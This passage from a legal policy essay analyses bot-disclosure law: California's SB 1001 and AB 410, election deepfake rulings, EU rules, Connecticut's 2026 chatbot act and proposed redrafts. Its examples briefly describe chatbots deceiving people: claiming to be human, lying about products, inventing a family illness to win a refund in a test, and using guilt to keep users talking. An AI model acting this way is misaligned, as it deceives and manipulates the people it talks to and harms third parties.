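Courts usually ask whether a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to a significant government interest. Lamo and Calo can see such an interest in preventing deceptive marketing and in protecting elections. They doubt that any single interest justifies requiring labels on every bot in every setting, so they recommend legislating for one context at a time and naming the harm in each.

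They also doubt that labels work well against political bots. Much of the damage comes from the number of accounts, as when thousands of them make a fringe opinion look popular or flood a discussion with nonsense. A label on each account would not stop a platform's software from counting the posts as signs of popularity. If a rule does little about the harm that justifies it, a court may find that the rule does not fit its purpose closely enough.

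However, narrowing a law by purpose has a legal drawback. Courts are fairly lenient toward rules about the manner of speaking, such as volume limits, if they apply whatever the subject. The Supreme Court has explained that a ban on using sound trucks only for political speech would not qualify, because it singles out a subject. Lamo and Calo accept that a bot law confined to commercial and electoral speech would not qualify either. The law review comment *I Smell a Bot* therefore suggests that lawmakers widen the commercial part of California's law and avoid expressly targeting political content.

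A law limited to certain purposes can also discourage lawful speech when it is unclear what those purposes cover. In Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they’re not human*, Calo asks how anyone can know that a bot is influencing an election, especially when its text is unpredictable. The operator of a bot that jokes about politicians may shut it down rather than find out whether the law applies. A duty that applied to all bots would at least be clear.

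### How SB 1001 became narrow

State Senator Bob Hertzberg's SB 1001 began in February 2018 as a technical bill about returning wine to sellers. In March he replaced the whole text with rules on bots. CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018) reproduces the successive versions, which changed the role of intent three times.

| Version | What the deployer must intend | Effect of a label | Duties of platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
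| 14 March | to mislead | no violation | investigate reported bots within 72 hours, then decide whether to label or remove them |
| 26 April | to mislead a person about the bot's artificial identity | without one, the law presumes this intent | the same |
| 25 May | the same | with one, the law presumes no such intent | the same, but for platforms of any size |
| 21 June | to mislead about identity, in order to deceive about content, in order to influence a sale or vote | complete defence | none |

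The April version would have removed much of the difficulty of proving intent. A prosecutor could have shown that an account was automated and unlabelled, and the deployer would then have had to explain that it had not meant to mislead anyone. The change came from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018). The committee thought the phrase "intention of misleading" needed clarifying, and it regarded the bill as "fairly narrow" because it covered only people who meant to mislead.

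EFF (2018) had already objected in a letter of 12 April. The letter mentioned poetry and satire but was mostly about the platforms' 72-hour deadline. EFF argued that platforms rushing to meet the deadline would find it easier to label or delete a reported account than to investigate it, and that trolls would exploit this by reporting their opponents. It pointed to copyright law, under which platforms had complied with absurd demands to remove material. EFF also said that a false label could silence someone almost as effectively as deletion, since people would stop listening.

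On 21 May, EFF (2018) set out the constitutional case against the bill, citing an early draft of Lamo and Calo's article. It called the bill an "across the board bot-labeling mandate" that would compel speech and expose anonymous speakers. That description was fair at the time, because the bill presumed bad intent from a missing label. Legislators reversed the presumption four days later. After that, an artist who left a bot unlabelled faced little risk unless they wanted the audience to mistake it for a person.

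The June amendment dealt with both sets of objections by deleting the platforms' duties and limiting the ban to certain purposes, which concerned content, sales and votes. A legislature worried mainly about wrongful takedowns could have deleted the duties and kept a general ban on misleading people about a bot's identity. In a post about the earlier text, EFF said it did not oppose labelling bots in principle but thought the bill's scope was too broad.

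Free speech was probably not the only pressure. The opponents listed by the Judiciary Committee in April were all business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations. Hertzberg said only that he had narrowed the bill to address concerns, according to Capital Public Radio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature but Not Without Opposition* (2018). He insisted that its core was unchanged: "We just want people to know that it's a computer." But the previous day's amendment had removed that general protection.

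The narrowed bill also had critics who wanted it to do more. Consumers Union (2018) opposed it on 30 August because the definition of a bot required almost complete automation. It argued that most fraudulent operations involved people, such as one employee running a hundred fake accounts with some help from software. It asked legislators to wait a year and target artificial amplification instead. The Assembly passed the bill the same day by 64 votes to 14, and the Senate agreed the next day by 32 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018).

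EFF celebrated the result as a likely model for other states. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, published after the law took effect, also recommends the law as a template, though it notes that the text does not make clear whether there is one intent requirement or two. It also acknowledges that some bots will go unlabelled, and treats this as an acceptable tradeoff for keeping a high bar for regulating speech.

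### AB 410 and the return of the general duty

In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed to add a general duty to California's law that would apply whatever a bot's purpose. The existing ban, with its limit to sales and votes, would have stayed beside it. Under the April text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it:

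- disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person
- answered truthfully if the person asked whether it was a bot or a human
- refrained from attempting to mislead the person about its identity

The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could believe to be human, so an obvious cartoon character in a video game was exempt. If another law had more detailed disclosure rules, that law applied instead. The lonely man's chatbot would have broken the bill's rules by claiming to be human, whatever its deployer had intended.

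Wilson agreed to exempt bots under some form of human oversight, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), and the word "autonomously" left them out of the bill. The Zurich researchers, who said they had checked every comment before posting it, could have relied on that exemption.

An earlier draft placed the duties on the bot itself. Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, worried that other wording in the bill might imply that an AI system was a person, and Wilson moved the duties to the people who use bots. The group also objected to the bill more broadly, because it thought that the 2018 law was right to link disclosure to deception for money or votes, and that whistleblowers might one day need anonymous bots. But it was open to adding more deceptive activities to the list.

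EFF argued in a letter of concern that a disclosure rule for all chatbots served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The committee called both points debatable. It conceded that a simple program giving prewritten answers is an extension of its programmer's speech. But it argued that generative systems are different because their programmers do not set the rules that produce each answer and often cannot predict what the answer will be.

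For support, the committee cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says AI has no First Amendment rights, just as toasters and television sets have none. It also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social-media companies moderate content. Barrett suggested that technology may "attenuate the connection" between what a system does and a human's right to free speech. The First Amendment protects the result when a company's algorithm carries out an editorial choice that people made, but it is less clear that any human has made an expressive choice when a language model determines what to remove.

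These authorities support the committee less than it implies. Barrett raised a question in a separate opinion, in a case that did not involve chatbots. Sunstein warns that restrictions on AI speech can still violate the rights of humans. The committee itself accepted that a bot might be so closely calibrated to someone's message that the bill would affect that person's rights, and that courts would have to decide such cases on their facts.

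The committee's second answer is stronger because it does not depend on who is speaking. The new duties would not have restricted what a bot could talk about, and courts often uphold disclosure rules as a milder alternative to bans. The remaining disagreement is about the government's interest. The committee believed that people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human in almost any context where they might be mistaken. Lamo and Calo would ask what harm the mistake does in each context. A court that accepted the committee's view could uphold a general duty to disclose, while one that agreed with Lamo and Calo would want separate evidence of harm for companion apps, clinics and art projects.

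The committee's argument about autonomy points to a problem with purpose requirements. The less a human controls what a bot says, the weaker the claim that a ban restricts human speech, and the harder it is to prove that a human intended the deception. If a chatbot learned to lie in training, a purpose requirement therefore does the least to protect free speech and the most to protect the company from liability.

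AB 410 stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, so no court ruled on whether it was constitutional. The committee did not vote on its merits, and the bill's failure is not evidence that the constitutional objections prevailed. AB 1609, the 2026 law on large businesses' customer-service chatbots, revives part of the idea but does not cover bots in general, so California has again legislated for a single setting.

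### What happened to election deepfake laws

States have fared poorly when courts have closely examined their laws against deceptive election deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, video or audio. These laws cover only one subject, usually for a few months before a vote, so limiting a law's purpose does not seem to protect it from constitutional challenge.

In 2024, California passed AB 2839, which prohibited people from knowingly distributing, with malice, materially deceptive election content that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects. "Malice" meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice, sued the state. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.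 He found that it regulated political speech based on its content and that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections, such as answering false videos with true information. The law let satirists publish if they added a label, but the required text was so large that it could have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

The judge also blocked a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. That ruling rested on a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so it offers little guidance on purpose limits.

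AB 2839 depended on the speaker's knowledge and the content's likely effect. Minnesota's law is closer to a purpose-limited ban, because it requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Kohls and a state legislator challenged that law too. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it because she found that Kohls's labelled parodies did not fall under it and that the legislator had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the purpose requirement made the law constitutional. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, brought its own challenge that April.

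Texas has the oldest of these laws. Since 2019 it has been a crime there to create a deepfake video with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election and have it published within 30 days of the vote. A neighbouring clause of the same section is even more relevant to bots because it dealt with deception about who was speaking. It punished anyone who, with the same intent, knowingly misrepresented the source of a campaign message. In *Ex parte Stafford* (2024), the state's highest criminal court held that this clause violated the First Amendment, even though it named a purpose and required knowledge.

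These cases suggest that limiting a law to certain purposes helps it survive a free speech challenge only if the government may regulate those purposes strictly. Deceiving someone to make a sale is close to fraud, and misleading commercial speech has little protection. Influencing elections is a central purpose of political speech, so a law that targets it faces the most demanding test. The sales part of section 17941 is therefore fairly safe, while the election part, which adds more to existing law, is vulnerable to challenge.

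The election half is easier to defend than the deepfake laws. It applies only to automated accounts, requires deception about both identity and content, and lets a deployer avoid liability by adding a plain label. The Supreme Court has also upheld disclosure rules for campaign advertisements, including in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). A state that wanted a legally safer rule for political bots might do better to require the label without regulating whether the message is true, as New Jersey did.

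### Why Europe has more room

European law also protects expression, but it does not treat every content-based rule as suspect, as American law does. Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees freedom of expression, and Article 52 permits limits that are set out in law, preserve the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The European Convention on Human Rights applies a similar test and lists protecting others' rights among the permissible aims. A European legislature can therefore weigh a user's autonomy directly against a company's freedom to design its chatbot, without first fitting the deception into a category such as fraud.

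False political speech still has protection in Europe. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a lawyer whom Ukraine had convicted of passing on a newspaper's false report that a presidential candidate had died. A European ban on every political falsehood would also face legal difficulty.

The EU AI Act protects free speech partly through exceptions. Article 50 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, but if the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, they may do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. That provision addresses much of Kohls's complaint, though it would not help an artist whose work depends on concealing that a bot is a bot. Article 5's threshold of significant harm keeps its ban from covering poems, pranks and most persuasion, which is part of what the list of purposes does in California's law.

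## Ways to draft a wider ban

To protect the lonely man, a legislature could reword section 17941 in at least six ways, each of which can fit into one sentence.

| Drafting choice | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Longer list of purposes | A person must not use a bot to mislead someone about its identity, and so about what it tells them, in order to obtain a sale, a vote, a donation, personal information or more of their time. |
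| Identity disclosure everywhere | Anyone who uses a bot to communicate with people must disclose at the outset that it is a bot and must not let it claim to be human. |
| Knowledge or reason to know | A person must not use a bot that the person knows, or has reason to know, is likely to deceive people about something that matters to their decisions. |
| Reasonable foreseeability | A person must not offer a bot to the public if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot will deceive people about something that matters to their decisions. |
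| Effect test with a harm threshold | A person must not use an AI system that deceives people, whatever anyone intended, if the deception causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. |
| Presumed purpose | If a bot deceives someone to its deployer's advantage, a court must presume that the deployer had the purposes section 17941 requires, unless records from the time show otherwise. |

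The next table shows which gaps each choice closes. It assumes that the longer list and the presumption keep California's disclosure defence and that the other four drop it.

| | Purpose not on the list | False identity, true content | Labelled bot that lies | Deception nobody aimed at | Small harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list | only for the purposes added | no | no | no | yes, for listed purposes |
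| Identity disclosure | yes | yes | no | yes, about identity | yes, about identity |
| Knowledge | yes | if identity matters to the user's decision | yes | if the company had warning | yes |
| Foreseeability | yes | if identity matters to the user's decision | yes | if the company could have expected it | yes |
| Effect test | if the harm is serious | if the harm is serious | if the harm is serious | if the harm is serious | no |
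| Presumed purpose | no | no | no | often | yes, for listed purposes |

### Adding purposes to the list

Adding purposes to the list changes the law the least. The claimant still has to prove the identity and content elements, but can then point to more purposes.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers manipulation meant to keep the user talking, a purpose that California's law omits. From 1 January 2027, operators of companion chatbots must take measures to stop the chatbots from using any manipulative technique "intended to extend interaction" on minors. The act lists eight such techniques, including excessive praise, urging a child to keep things from a parent, and simulating loneliness or guilt when the child tries to end a conversation. The last closely matches the farewells De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

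A longer list of purposes is clear and adds little burden for honest companies. But a legislature can list only the purposes it has thought of, and some additions would cause constitutional trouble. Adding "more of their time" would mostly affect commercial services. Adding "to change their opinions" would cover the Zurich experiment and the Russian campaign, but also much political speech.

### Requiring disclosure everywhere

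A general disclosure duty is the easiest of the six to enforce. The state has to show that a bot communicated with someone and either failed to identify itself or claimed to be human, which a saved chat may prove. AB 410 would have created such a duty in California, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains one.

Connecticut's act protects adults as well as children who use companion chatbots. An operator must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from claiming to be human, or from producing anything that "refutes or conflicts with" a disclosure that it is not. Those words cover Big sis Billie's claim "I'm REAL." Because the act requires only reasonable measures, an operator that had tested its chatbot carefully would not break the law if the chatbot made the claim once. AB 410 was stricter in form because it required the deployer to "ensure" that the bot did not attempt to mislead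 anyone about its identity, but people could dispute whether software can attempt anything.

A ban this broad would cover too much. The woman whose AI agent writes her email would have to tell a grieving friend that a bot had written the condolences. Artists and anonymous critics would face the problems that Lamo and Calo described. Exempting private correspondence and art would help, but it would also lead to more disputes about what counts as either.

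### What experiments on labels found

Disclosure could replace a ban on deception if people discounted what a labelled bot told them. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human had, and gave the rest no label. On average, the messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate participants thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

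Of the participants who saw a label about who had written the message, 94.6 per cent believed it, yet the message persuaded them about as much as it persuaded everyone else. The labels' failure was therefore not due to people ignoring or doubting them.

Other experiments have found that labels do matter. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a health authority such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But in a third, people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In a fourth, disclosure had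 very little effect when the AI had tailored its message to the reader's personality.

That last result suggests that a label may have the least effect when a chatbot has the most information about its user. This matters most for companion chatbots, which collect a great deal of it. The evidence is thin, however. These experiments measured reactions to messages and advice, while the lonely man is in something closer to a relationship. Learning that his companion is artificial might completely change what he wants from it.

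An identity rule is therefore a poor substitute for a ban on content deception. If an AI label doesn't make readers think a message is less accurate, labelling Dana as an AI will do little to protect a customer when Dana says that leaky boots are waterproof. The label does still tell people what they are talking to, which they may want to know for its own sake.

### Asking what the company knew

Under a knowledge standard, a claimant would not have to prove what a company wanted. Elm's manager, who read complaints about Dana's lies and changed nothing, would be liable from the day they read them. A "reason to know" standard would go further and also cover a manager who never opened the complaints. The claimant would rely on complaint logs, test results and press reports, which are easier to interpret than evidence of someone's aims.

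Legislatures already use such wording for other facts. Connecticut's rules for minors bind any operator that knows or has "reason to believe" that it is dealing with a child. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* suggests that this may require operators to pay attention to contextual signals, which presumably include a user's mention of homework. The FTC proposed "reason to know" for companies that supply impersonators with tools, then set it aside after the industry objected.

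Every provider of a general-purpose chatbot knows that some of its answers are false, so a ban on knowingly offering such a bot would, read literally, forbid the whole product. The word "likely" in the model wording helps by narrowing the question to the risk in a particular kind of conversation, but courts would have to decide how high that risk must be. A standard that requires actual knowledge would also reward companies for not testing. A "reason to know" standard reduces that reward but doesn't remove it, because a company that never tested can still argue that it had no warning.

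### Connecticut's foreseeability rule

A foreseeability standard depends on what a reasonable company would have expected, so it doesn't require anyone to have warned the company or complained. Connecticut nearly adopted an unusually strong version in 2026, and several accounts of its law still describe that version as if it had passed.

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), dated 2 April, sets out the committee's bill. It prohibited operators from providing an AI companion to a minor if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was "capable of" any of these:

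- encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating or the unlawful use of alcohol or drugs
- discouraging the child from seeking help from a mental-health professional or a suitable adult
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- romantic or sexual interaction
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety
- giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to maximise the time the child spends on it
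- optimising engagement in a way that overrides the other prohibitions
- offering mental-health services, with a narrow exception for clinically tested products under professional supervision

The state would have had to show only that a chatbot was foreseeably capable of doing any of these things, even if it had never done them. An operator could have defended itself by showing that it had reasonably determined the user to be an adult, but the bill offered no defence for having built good safeguards. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $25,000, and children or their parents could have sued for actual and punitive damages.

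The word "capable" makes the rule too broad, because a determined teenager can probably coax almost any general-purpose model into a romantic scene, and every operator can foresee this. The bill also defined a companion as any AI model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation, which includes ordinary chatbots. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) concluded that the rule might work as a ban on providing chatbots to anyone under 18 in Connecticut. California's governor vetoed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025 for that reason, although its definition of a companion was much narrower. The law firm also expected free-speech challenges to the clause on validating beliefs, the only item on the list that directly concerned accuracy.

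Connecticut's senators then rewrote the rule. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5 (File 338, as amended by Senate "A")* (2026), the new text covered only chatbots that give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship. It replaced the test of foreseeable capability with a duty to take preventive measures.

| | Committee bill, early April | Act, May 2026 |
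|---|---|---|
| Test for minors | the chatbot is foreseeably capable of a listed harm | the operator lacks measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed harms |
| Operator's knowledge of age | a defence if it reasonably determined that the user was an adult | applies if it knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor |
| Validation ahead of accuracy | listed | removed |
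| Keeping the child talking | unpredictable rewards | manipulative techniques intended to extend interaction |
| Enforcement | attorney general, and private suits over harm to minors | attorney general |

The amended bill became law on 27 May (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*). DLA Piper's alert of 7 May quotes the committee's wording as if it were the law, and Tobey and colleagues repeated the description in September. The mistake is easy to make because the legislature's summary of the amended bill still referred to what a companion is "capable of", although the detailed analysis below it did not.

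The final text is much easier to comply with, perhaps too easy. If most companies do little to stop their chatbots from flattering children, a company that does equally little can argue that it meets the industry's standard. A duty to take *reasonable* measures would let a court find that the whole industry had been careless. With that change, a foreseeability test could work for deception. The claimant would show that the lie was predictable, and the company would be liable unless it had made a reasonable effort to prevent it.

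### Federal proposals on unintended harm

Several proposals in Congress would also hold companies responsible without proof of intent. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act would apply product-liability law to AI, so a claimant could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn, according to a US Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

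The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, is more ambitious. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises civil penalties for violations and calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

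Whether the bill covers a deception depends largely on the words "third parties". When a personal assistant invented a mother's illness to get a refund in the Vals AI test, the train company was plainly a third party. The lonely man is the chatbot's own user, so a court might decide that he isn't one. The court would also have to decide whether telling a lie counts as taking an action against someone. The bill is about frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, so it would be more likely to apply to the provider of Dana's model than to the shop. Hashim and colleagues add that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

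Another proposal, from Senators Hawley and Murphy, would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable, but only for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026) describes renewed calls for rules on who should pay.

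Strict liability would go furthest. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, would apply it to frontier developers and allow class actions. The group argues that this gives developers a strong reason to make models safe before release. That argument is persuasive for catastrophes, which are rare and do enormous damage. But if strict liability covered every false sentence a chatbot produces, a careful provider would be as liable as a careless one, and the cheapest way to avoid liability might be to make the chatbot refuse to answer questions about voting or medicine.

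### Effects and presumptions

An effect test ignores the company's state of mind. As Article 5 of the EU AI Act shows, the claimant then has to prove other things, including a causal link between the deception and a serious harm. The phrase "purpose or effect" is also familiar in American law. Connecticut's definition of sexual harassment covers sexual conduct with the "purpose or effect of substantially interfering" with someone's work, or of creating a hostile working environment. A bot law could cover deception with the purpose or effect of substantially interfering with a person's decisions.

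That threshold would be lower than Europe's "significant harm." It might cover a companion chatbot that keeps a man from sleeping for a month, well before he loses his job. But "substantially" is vague too. Courts have had decades of workplace cases to work out what it means, but almost none about chatbots. The lower the threshold, the more exceptions the law would need for things like phishing tests and surprise parties.

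A presumption keeps the purpose requirement but shifts some of the burden of producing evidence to the defendant. The claimant would prove that Dana lied and that the shop profited, and the shop would then have to produce records showing that it had not wanted this. This makes sense to the extent that the shop holds the system prompts, test results and messages. In the April 2018 draft of SB 1001, legislators tried a simpler presumption that a missing label showed bad intent.

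Of the four shops that sell the same boots, Ash could rebut the presumption about content by producing the supplier's assurance that the boots were waterproof. Elm's complaint log would prevent it from rebutting the presumption. Birch never told Dana to lie, but if it kept no records, a court would have to treat it as having intended something it never thought about. Large companies with compliance departments would find the presumption easier to rebut than village bakeries would. An anonymous artist could hardly rebut it without giving up anonymity, so a legislature would do well to apply the presumption only to businesses.

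The rule would also need to specify what the records must show. One model is the section of Connecticut's act on discrimination by automated hiring tools. It lets a court consider an employer's efforts to test for bias, including how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. The version that DLA Piper quotes would also have directed courts to consider a "lack of evidence" of testing, but the enacted text omits those words. A presumption of purpose would need them, because otherwise a company could benefit from keeping no records.

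### Two new versions of section 17941

The first redraft, here called the label draft, combines New Jersey's duty to disclose with Connecticut's rule against contradicting the disclosure, and drops the limit to sales and votes:

*A person who uses a bot to communicate with another person in California online shall disclose clearly and conspicuously at the outset that it is a bot, and shall take reasonable measures to prevent it from claiming to be human or contradicting the disclosure.*

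The alternative, the deception draft, covers false content as well. It applies only to businesses, and the present ban on using bots to deceive voters would stay beside it:

*A business shall not offer a bot to people in California if it knows, or has reason to know, that the bot is likely to deceive them about a fact that matters to their decisions, including decisions to buy something or to continue a conversation, unless it has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Disclosing that it is a bot is a reasonable measure only against deception about its identity.*

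Either draft would also need an enforcement clause, and could borrow the one in the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), the text of AB 410.

| Case | Present law | Label draft | Deception draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial: Elm keeps an unlabelled Dana after customers complain of its lies | uncertain | breach | breach |
| Research: the Zurich experiment, with users in California | no breach | breach, if the accounts were bots | no breach |
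| Companion: a free, unlabelled app tells the lonely man that it is human | no breach | breach | breach, if the company had reason to know |

Under the label draft, Elm broke the law by omitting the label, whatever the manager intended. But Elm could comply by adding a label and stopping Dana from claiming to be human, without correcting the false claim about the boots. Under the deception draft, the label would not excuse that claim, and Elm would have to correct it or show that it had made a reasonable attempt to do so. For sales, the deception draft overlaps heavily with consumer law, and its main advantage would be to state the company's duty in advance.

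If the Zurich accounts counted as bots, the label draft would outlaw the experiment unless the researchers labelled them. It would also outlaw Kevin Munger's test of online rebukes. An exception for participants who agree beforehand to be deceived would not cover either study, since nobody asked the users. The deception draft would allow both because neither involved a business offering a bot to the public. It would be more likely to cover a supplement company that ran the same accounts to test its sales pitches.

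Both drafts would protect the lonely man better than the present law does. The label draft entitles him to a notice whatever the company intended. The deception draft treats his decision to stay up talking as one that matters, so it could cover him even if he bought nothing. The state would still have to show that tests, complaints or common knowledge had given the company reason to expect the lie. A provider could hardly deny having had reason to expect it in 2026 if its chatbot regularly claimed to be human when asked. The deception draft might also cover general-purpose chatbots that get voting dates wrong, because a court might read "deceive" to include honest error. A legislature that didn't want a general duty of accuracy would have to exclude isolated mistakes.

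Neither draft would cover an app that labels itself, admits to being artificial, and answers a user's goodnight with "You're leaving already?", because that reply contains no lie. Connecticut's clause on simulated loneliness and guilt could cover it if the legislature extended the clause to adults. But the clause applies only to techniques "intended" to prolong the conversation, so the state would again have to prove intent by someone at the company.
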